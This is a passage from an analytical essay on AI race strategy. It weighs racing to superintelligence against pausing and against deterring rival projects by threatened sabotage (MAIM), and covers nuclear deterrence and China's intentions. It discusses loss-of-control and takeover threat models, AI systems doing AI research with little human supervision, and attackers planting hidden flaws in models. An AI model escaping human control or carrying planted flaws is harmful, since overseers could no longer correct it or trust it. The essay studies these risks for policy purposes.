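| A lead can pay for safety | With a lead, one's own state is less likely to lose control than the rival would be |
| Domination is bad enough | Nothing: this premise concerns value |

Some invented figures show how the premises combine. Suppose that after a unilateral pause the rival has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence. If it does, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing control of it, and if it keeps control, it has a 50 per cent chance of achieving lasting domination over the state that paused. The chance of domination is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28 per cent, and the chance of loss of control is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 per cent.

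Now suppose that the state races, and that somebody is certain to build superintelligence. If the state has a long lead, the rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning and, if it wins, still has a 30 per cent chance of losing control. The state uses its lead to reduce its own chance of losing control to 15 per cent. In a close race, each side is equally likely to win, and the winner has a 40 per cent chance of losing control because neither side dares to slow down.

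| | Loss of control | Rival domination |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause alone** | 24% | 28% |
| **Race with a long lead** | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| **Race neck and neck** | 40% | 15% |

If the winner has a long lead, racing makes both disasters less likely, so there is no need to decide which is worse. A close race reduces the chance of domination by 13 percentage points but raises the chance of losing control by 16, so it would be better than pausing only if domination were the worse disaster. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether the winner would have a long lead.

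Aschenbrenner himself warned that barely winning a close race would probably be a pyrrhic victory. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing takes time and money away from safety research and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage points out that commercial rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. If one country's racing also makes its rival hurry, the country may lose the lead that was supposed to make racing safe.

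Aschenbrenner proposed that American laboratories protect their methods and model weights from theft, which would lengthen the American lead without making anybody less careful. But a country could do this while developing AI slowly, so it is an argument for security more than for speed.

### Domination compared with extinction

But if racing does increase the risk of extinction, its supporters must show that domination is bad enough to justify the increase. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) invoked the slogan "Better dead than Red" in *Superintelligence Strategy* because they feared that officials would make this judgement too readily. They wrote that if several powers gambled this way, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

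They preferred a standard from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. A 10 per cent risk of losing control is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

This contrast doesn't settle what a government should do if it expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway. The physicists could calculate the chance of igniting the atmosphere, but nobody can yet show that the chance of losing control of superintelligence is below three in a million. A government that adopted Compton's limit would therefore have to give up building superintelligence for the foreseeable future. Whether that is wise depends partly on how bad the rival's victory would be.

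Aschenbrenner thought a dictatorship with superintelligence could be permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines, watch everyone, and use near-perfect lie detection to find the disloyal, which would make rebellion practically impossible. McMahan had argued that nuclear war would be worse for future generations than Soviet domination, but he assumed that Soviet rule would eventually end. A dictatorship that never ended would harm every later generation, so his comparison can't be applied directly to this case.

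Permanence makes domination much worse, but extinction is permanent too. Most people under a lasting dictatorship might still find their lives worth living, as McMahan thought most did under Soviet rule, and their rulers might become less harsh over time. It is also hard to be confident that, over thousands of years, no succession crisis or change of heart would weaken a regime's control, whereas humanity cannot recover from extinction.

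Aschenbrenner's own reason for valuing freedom supports the same conclusion. He said he didn't know which values were right, so he trusted societies that could experiment and correct their errors. Extinction would end that process more completely than any dictatorship could.

The ranking could still reverse if the regime made most lives worse than no life at all. This is possible, but it would take much more than an authoritarian state winning the race. Aschenbrenner conceded that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone.

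An American victory would not remove the danger of dictatorship either. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone seize absolute power in the United States. If the chance of a permanent dictatorship were 30 per cent after a Chinese victory and 10 per cent after an American one, an American victory would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points rather than 30. Supporters of racing should compare this smaller reduction with the added risk of extinction.

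Extinction seems considerably worse than even a lasting dictatorship, as long as most lives under the dictatorship would be worth living. The possibility of permanent rule narrows the difference and can justify accepting some added risk of extinction to avoid such rule, but not a large added risk for a modest reduction in the chance of domination.

### Whether the winner could defeat a nuclear deterrent

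A state cannot easily dominate a rival that could answer with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would remove this obstacle. In his view, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces before being noticed, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that the winner of the race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If it does not, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states that fear losing their deterrent will take desperate measures to keep it. They might let more officers order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. Goldstein and Salib weren't sure which outcome was more likely.

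Fearon is more confident that deterrence would survive. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. He infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would give a country little power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Conquest would require either a first strike that destroyed practically all the rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence against the ones that survived.

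A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or moving its submarines to large inland lakes. If missile defences became very good, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance.

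Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reach a similar but more tentative view in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). They say that destroying 95 per cent of an arsenal would not be enough, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads and the surviving weapons could still do unacceptable damage. They think cyberattack is the most plausible way to weaken a deterrent, because it might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the remaining launchers. But an attacker could not test the cyberattack on the real target without risking war, and some states have arranged for their forces to retaliate even if they lose contact with their leaders.

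Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less sure what would happen if AI advanced very quickly. Defenders have many countermeasures, some as simple as putting nets over roads to hide mobile launchers, but need time to adopt them. If one country's abilities improved faster than others could adapt, there could be dangerous periods in which a first strike looked possible. The leading country would still have to gamble on a technology that nobody had used in war.

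*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case on the other side by focusing on cost. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The country with the missiles can then defeat any missile shield by building more of them. If AI did most of the engineering and reduced the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage would pass to the country with the shield. The same savings could pay for large satellite networks that track submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s.

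This answers the objection that such projects are too expensive, but not the objection that nobody can test them together. They would also take years to build, and rivals would see some of the work and have time to respond. Pimpale expects that a rival that only built more weapons would eventually lose on cost, but a rival could also try to sabotage the leader's AI projects while the gap was still small. So the danger is greatest if one country keeps a large lead for several years and its rivals respond slowly.

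Someone might object that all these authors underestimate superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy offers protection, and racing makes little sense either. Nobody could safely trust their own government with that kind of power. This is a serious problem for supporters of racing, because the more power they expect the winner to have, the less reassuring it is for their own side to win.

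Nuclear weapons therefore make it unlikely that a country such as the United States or China would come under foreign rule if it lost the race. The loser could still be much worse off. Goldstein and Salib expect that a defeated United States could defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Countries without nuclear weapons or a dependable nuclear ally would have less protection. A Chinese victory might still lead to lasting domination of some parts of the world, though probably not of the country deciding whether to race.

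The same reasoning creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which was for the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. If China's deterrent survived an American victory, China could refuse to follow them. The United States might still persuade China by sharing the benefits of superintelligence, but it could not count on forcing China to comply.

### What China is doing

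People who claim that a rival will build superintelligence anyway usually mean China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, doubts that China is racing to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance. He concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created and spread almost all of that story. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in policies that help it compete. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

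China's public behaviour is limited evidence of whether it is racing, because a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would not announce a race. Aschenbrenner's argument also doesn't require China to be racing yet. He expected China to start when AI's economic and military value became obvious, and AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote.

Critics reply that American policy could itself cause China to start racing. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China may feel forced to race if people come to see AI development as a race. Both sides can therefore expect a Chinese effort while disagreeing about its cause. American restraint might delay or prevent that effort if the main cause would be fear of the United States, but it would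 do little if the main cause would be progress in AI.

How far behind China is matters as much as what it intends. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead and gave this as a reason to keep going. But the further ahead a country is, the more time it can spend on safety without being overtaken. A large lead in computing power would make the United States more likely to win and reduce its need to hurry. Selling advanced chips to China would shrink that lead, and the theft of a finished model could erase most of the American lead in AI overnight.

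Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might prefer to let American companies go first and follow quickly behind. In that case, China would reach superintelligence sooner if the United States went faster. American racing could then bring both countries to the dangerous stage earlier, without giving the United States the long lead that Aschenbrenner thought it needed.

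## The case for deterring AI projects by threatened sabotage

A state that fears losing the race to superintelligence could try to stop its rival instead of outrunning it. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version of this policy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would answer any rival's bid for dominance through AI with "preventive sabotage". The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

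### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the claim that a rival's project endangers other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival keeps control of a superintelligent system, it might overwhelm everyone else as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including its own allies. Other governments therefore have a motive to stop the project even if they don't know which would happen. Promises would not remove this motive. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

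Supporters of this strategy most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. It could set off an intelligence explosion, and people would be most likely to lose control during it because they would be supervising very little of the work.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could already disrupt an advanced AI project. Such a project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. In 2025 they judged security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" and thought powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could protect itself against all this, but doing so would slow it down.

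A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects and covertly interfering with them. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Moving up this escalation ladder one step at a time would give the rival several chances to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to make the arrangement less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider threatening and how they would respond, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways a rival might see as preparation for a breakout. Over time, inspections could replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja present all this as a way to get through a dangerous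 period until states can agree on something more stable.

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Its creators presented it to a wider audience in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected it to "become the default regime" and called on the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and warn rivals that it would respond to destabilising projects. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, says policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

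In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original proposal blurred its forecast with its recommendation. In an unsigned comment below the article, someone writing as one of the proposal's creators conceded that it could have been clearer. The commenter forecast that states can cripple each other's AI projects and will have reason to, and recommended that they keep their projects vulnerable to such sabotage even as the technology changes.

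States might sabotage each other's AI projects and end up at war, in which case the forecast would be right but the recommendation wrong. But if states are going to threaten sabotage anyway, it makes sense to ask how they can do so more safely. Much of Hendrycks and Khoja's defence depends on this point, and therefore on whether the forecast is right.

### Retaliation and prevention

Sabotage may prevent the harm altogether because it comes before the rival has finished its system, whereas nuclear retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack that provokes it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this makes MAIM very different from MAD, and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

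| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| **When the state acts** | After an attack | Before the rival finishes its system |
| **What it acts on** | A launch or an explosion | A judgement about what the project will become |
| **What it can achieve** | Punishment, but the harm is already done | Delay, or an end to the project |
| **Chance that it works** | Very high if the weapons survive | Unknown |
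| **Hardest thing to convince the rival of** | That the state would really retaliate | That the sabotage will end if the rival stops |

This difference changes a moral puzzle that Kavka found in nuclear deterrence. Each of these claims seems true:

- It would be wrong to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent people.
- It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
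- If it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to intend to do it should those circumstances arise.

These claims cannot all be true. Kavka called the last one the Wrongful Intentions Principle, and it is hard to reject. Someone who fully intends to kill a neighbour at the next insult is hardly a better person because the neighbour stays polite. Kavka nevertheless thought the principle fails for deterrence. An intention to retaliate can influence the rival, and if it deters them, nobody carries it out. A leader can form it while desperately hoping never to act on it.

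Kavka also argued that a leader who is both rational and morally good could not sincerely intend to retaliate, because such a leader would know that the reasons against it were conclusive. To make the threat real, the leader would have to become a worse person, or hand the decision to someone vengeful or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

MAIM avoids most of this. If sabotaging a data centre would probably prevent a catastrophe and harm few people, a good leader can intend to do it, because they would still have a good reason to do it when the time came. The threat is also easier to believe. A rival might doubt that anyone would destroy cities for no benefit, but it has less reason to doubt that a frightened government would damage a data centre to save itself.

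Threats at the top of the escalation ladder raise Kavka's paradox again. If an attack on a data centre would probably start a nuclear war, carrying it out could be wrong even if threatening it would have kept everyone safe. The same is true of threats to punish a rival by attacking targets unrelated to AI, since destroying them might do nothing to stop the project.

On the lower rungs of the ladder, a different moral problem replaces this one. Supporters of nuclear deterrence could hope that nobody would ever carry out the threat, but a government that practises MAIM may have to act on a prediction. A state that retaliates knows that its rival has attacked, whereas a state that sabotages an AI project cannot be sure whether it is preventing a disaster or attacking people who would have done it no harm.

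Prevention also makes it harder to reassure a rival. A state gains little by retaliating against a country that has not attacked it, so staying peaceful offers some protection. But a state might gain a lot by sabotaging an AI project that is not yet dangerous, especially if it wants to win the race. A rival that halts its work must also trust the other side to stop. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. MAIM therefore works best when the state making the threat also limits its own AI development.

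### Knowing when to strike

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including a clear trigger, visible attacks, a known attacker and weapons that can survive a first strike. They think MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a known attacker and survivable weapons matter for retaliation, which MAIM does not depend on. That is a fair answer, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can tell who is responsible. But it does not address the problems of visibility and the trigger, since a state has to know what its rival is doing before it can prevent anything.

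In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could know enough about rival AI projects to deter them. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms and training methods, which are harder to observe. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Arnold adds that many laboratories may share the work, that a breakthrough could come too fast for spies to report it, and that spying to get early warning looks much like spying to steal the technology.

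Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly concluding that it is close to superintelligence. They might then order a needless attack. They might also miss a new design that does put China ahead.

Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 100 large AI projects are real bids, and that spies correctly identify 80 per cent of these but wrongly raise the alarm over 20 per cent of the others. They would flag 8 dangerous projects and 18 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A government that waits for stronger evidence will make fewer unnecessary attacks but miss more real bids.

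Fear of being attacked makes this worse. If each government thinks the other will strike as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. They argue that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and that inspections would give governments a clearer view of each other's projects.

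Refusing to adopt MAIM would not make rival projects easier to see. But a public policy of attacking threatening projects gives each side more reason to hide its work and to fear what the other is hiding. Whether MAIM reduces the danger therefore depends on having inspections as well as threats.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks this argument is circular. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence.) Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But a state that needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line cannot credibly threaten to respond to a crossing until it has those inspections. Abecassis thinks the state would have to demand inspections by threatening something else, which would be much more like blackmail.

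It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI systems take over research gradually, so a rival could advance in steps too small to justify one, a tactic known as salami slicing. Abecassis points out that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they can add to them after training. By the time a recursion is obvious, it may be too late to interrupt it.

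Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the threshold. Similarly, Delaney notes that NATO has not specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, but that the possibility probably makes Russia more cautious.

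These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they concern events that everyone can see. If the power fails across a country or a jet crosses a border, the only doubt is how severe the response will be. With AI, governments may also disagree about whether anything has happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited sabotage could serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far. This would work only if the rival understood the message. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, partly because it can look like an accident, but a company that thinks its equipment has failed will repair it and carry on. To send a clear signal, the attacker has to give up some secrecy.

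Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Spies can monitor both more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But drawing the line there would stop advanced AI development altogether, making the policy close to a pause enforced by threats. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, wanted states to keep developing AI under mutual surveillance.

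### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis thinks the available forms of sabotage would mostly cause delays. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware might be harder to attack, because different organisations operate it in different places. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them.

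The exercises are weak evidence, as Abecassis acknowledges, because there were few of them and the players were guessing what sabotage could do. Delaney thinks AI computing is still centralised enough to be fairly easy to damage. Attackers might also plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The victim might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes, even if it still worked.

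Whether delay is enough depends on the purpose of the threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in a 2025 commentary for the research institute RAND that the threat of delay might not deter a determined rival. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they observed that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it might as well try to continue.

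A simple calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Suppose a government values winning at 20 times the cost of the attempt, and loses only that cost if sabotage stops the project for good. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, trying is worthwhile as long as:

(1 − s) × 20 > 1

A government that valued winning at 20 times the cost of trying would keep trying whenever the chance of successful sabotage was below 95 per cent. If it valued winning at 100 times the cost, it would keep trying unless that chance was above 99 per cent. So the more powerful a rival believes superintelligence would be, the harder it is to deter by making failure likely.

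Threatened sabotage deters a rival by making its project likely to fail. Strategists distinguish this from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. Abecassis thinks MAIM would need punishment to outweigh such a large prize. Adding punishment would strengthen the threat but also make war more likely. Abecassis also thinks a cautious government might back down sooner than the calculation implies, because leaders may not want to risk a huge investment on a small chance of success.

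Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose a less provocative way to develop AI than a recursion. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least learn how far it was prepared to go. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would carry on regardless once it expected sabotage.

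Their reply makes a good case for delay, but the benefit depends on how developers use the time. Aschenbrenner wanted a country with a two-year lead to stop for six months to do safety work, and a delay of that length could matter a great deal if developers used it in the same way. If they used it to rebuild their data centres and then hurried to make up the lost time, loss of control might become more likely.

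### The risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney regard escalation as MAIM's biggest problem. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders would have to weigh this before sabotaging an American AI project, and might prefer to risk domination. A missile attack on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. Delaney notes that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear, so the United States might mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one.

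Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague warnings can deter. The example supports their argument about red lines but counts against their argument about sabotage, because the threat might also deter the attacks that MAIM relies on. If China believes that the United States would retaliate severely for an attack on the American AI industry, the United States can race with less fear of interruption.

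Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, according to Mazarr's restatement in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They also thought the threat of sabotage would give a state close to superintelligence a reason to hurry, since finishing first might make it safe from attack.

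Hendrycks and Khoja think conflict over superintelligence is likely with or without MAIM. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a war if it saw no other way of stopping its rivals. A clear escalation ladder would give such a state less drastic options and give its rivals time to negotiate. They add that seeking total dominance is an act of aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand the danger, just as they accepted MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

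Governments might come to accept such attacks, but the self-defence argument only helps if both sides see the situation the same way. An American company training a commercial model might not think it was bidding for world dominance, and the American government might regard an attack on it as unprovoked. Each state could sincerely believe it was defending itself. The argument that sabotage offers a milder option is more persuasive, since a government that can interfere with a training run may not feel forced to choose between war and doing nothing. But having that option may also tempt it to act when it would otherwise have waited.

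*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make states more likely to attack a rival to stop it from gaining AGI. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, this RAND research finds the danger greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the changes will be rapid and the first state's lead will last. The same beliefs would make a threat of sabotage credible, since a government that doubts them has little reason to attack. But they may also lead a government to go beyond the lower steps of the ladder.

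Racing could also lead to preventive war. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among the catastrophic risks of a race, and suggests that carefully designed deterrence might be part of the alternative. Someone who rejects MAIM because it could lead to war should therefore ask how a rival would respond to an unrestrained race. The comparison is less favourable to MAIM if nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, as Fearon expects, because states would then have less reason to fear domination and so less reason to attack. They could still fear loss of control, which nuclear weapons cannot deter.

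### Resilience as an alternative

Some of MAIM's critics recommend nearly the opposite policy. Mazarr, writing in 2026, suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to keep up with its rivals, improve its intelligence gathering, and disperse and defend its AI industry so that it is harder to damage. His argument depends on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country power over the others. He also thinks that MAD was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

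Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also take inspiration from the Cold War. They want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to help the country avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

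These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether data centres should be protected. Mazarr thinks protecting them makes everyone calmer, because a state that can survive an attack has less need to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection looks like preparation for a breakout, and the commenter below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested threatening any rival that tried to build a large data centre underground. Mazarr's policy is safer if AI progress is gradual, but if a recursion could produce superintelligence within months, protected data centres would leave other states unable to interrupt it and unprotected if its creators lost control.

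Governments have shown little sign so far of adopting MAIM. Mazarr found that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI well mattered as much as having the best model. In 2025 Abecassis asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's projects, beyond restricting exports. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The bombing confirmed that data centres can be military targets, but it was part of a wider war and not an attempt to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

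Governments would try to hide the early steps of escalation, so the lack of evidence does not prove that nothing is happening. But deterrence requires the rival to know about the threat. Secret sabotage without a warning might slow a project, but it would not persuade anyone to abandon the race in advance. For now, MAIM looks more like a prediction of how governments will behave once they are frightened than a description of how they already behave.

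### The odds that matter

A government deciding whether to attack an AI project needs to know how likely the project is to end in disaster, how likely an attack is to stop it, and how likely the attack is to start a nuclear war. Suppose the project has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project permanently. The attack then reduces the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. If it also carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, attacking has the better expected outcome unless nuclear war would be more than four times as bad as the disaster.

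If the attack has only a 10 per cent chance of stopping the project permanently, it reduces the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points. It would then be worthwhile only if nuclear war were less serious than the disaster. These invented figures leave out the value of a temporary delay, but they show why it matters so much whether sabotage works. The calculation for adopting MAIM as a policy is harder, because a successful threat would make the attack unnecessary, while a false alarm could cause a war over a harmless project.

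Delaney has offered some actual estimates. They concern a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

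Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. Lowering each by 15 percentage points reduces it to about 11 per cent, and raising each by 15 points increases it to about 48 per cent.

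They also combine some probabilities that a government would want to know separately. The 60 per cent for China's attacks covers both whether China would dare to attack and whether the attacks would work. The first estimate partly covers detection, since China has to notice what the United States is doing before it can fear the result.

Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be desirable. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how far extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how much better or worse the future would be if the United States shared power with China. Someone might accept a considerable risk of war to get a long delay if they think AI will almost certainly escape control without one, but they have much less reason to if they think American developers will probably keep control.

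The most important missing figure is the risk of escalation. On Delaney's numbers, there is about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States refuses to back down. The outcome could then range from rebuilding in better-protected data centres to nuclear war. Neither Delaney nor Hendrycks and Khoja estimate how likely war would be in that case.

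## The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause want to stop work on superintelligence, preferably in every country at once, to gain time for safety research. They think that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, and that a country gains nothing by winning the race if it then loses control of the system. Supporters of MAIM also want time for safety research, but they hope to gain it by threatening to sabotage any project that moves too fast.

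A delay only helps if people use it to reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, developers who spend a year's pause on these problems could greatly reduce the danger.

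### Who would stop, and for how long

Sometimes "pause" means that one company or country stops regardless of what others do. Anthropic did this on a small scale in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial", and more than 100 staff were moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company also stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

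*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. A leading company can lose six weeks and still be close to the front, but if the United States alone halted for an unknown length of time, it could lose its whole lead.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

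In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its builders. They therefore want a worldwide treaty that would put even small clusters of advanced chips under international monitoring. On their view, building superintelligence would not let any country dominate the others, because no country would survive it.

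Several proposals from 2026 would slow AI down without stopping it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include independent evaluators inside AI companies and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over all the work of improving themselves. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, the share used for this research falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

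Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. More ambitious plans involve governments. Rendall and colleagues cite calls for international restrictions or a moratorium, including *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and others, and William MacAskill's proposal for a global convention on the intelligence explosion.

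### Why winning might not make a country safe

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the winner of the race would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and care most about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a country that races puts itself in extreme danger.

The first danger is war. If China's leaders believe that an American project will soon leave them defenceless, they have a strong reason to attack it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of this:

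- China has not realised what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States hides how far it has got. But rivals can watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- China expects to win. But then the race must be close, which leaves the United States no spare time for safety.

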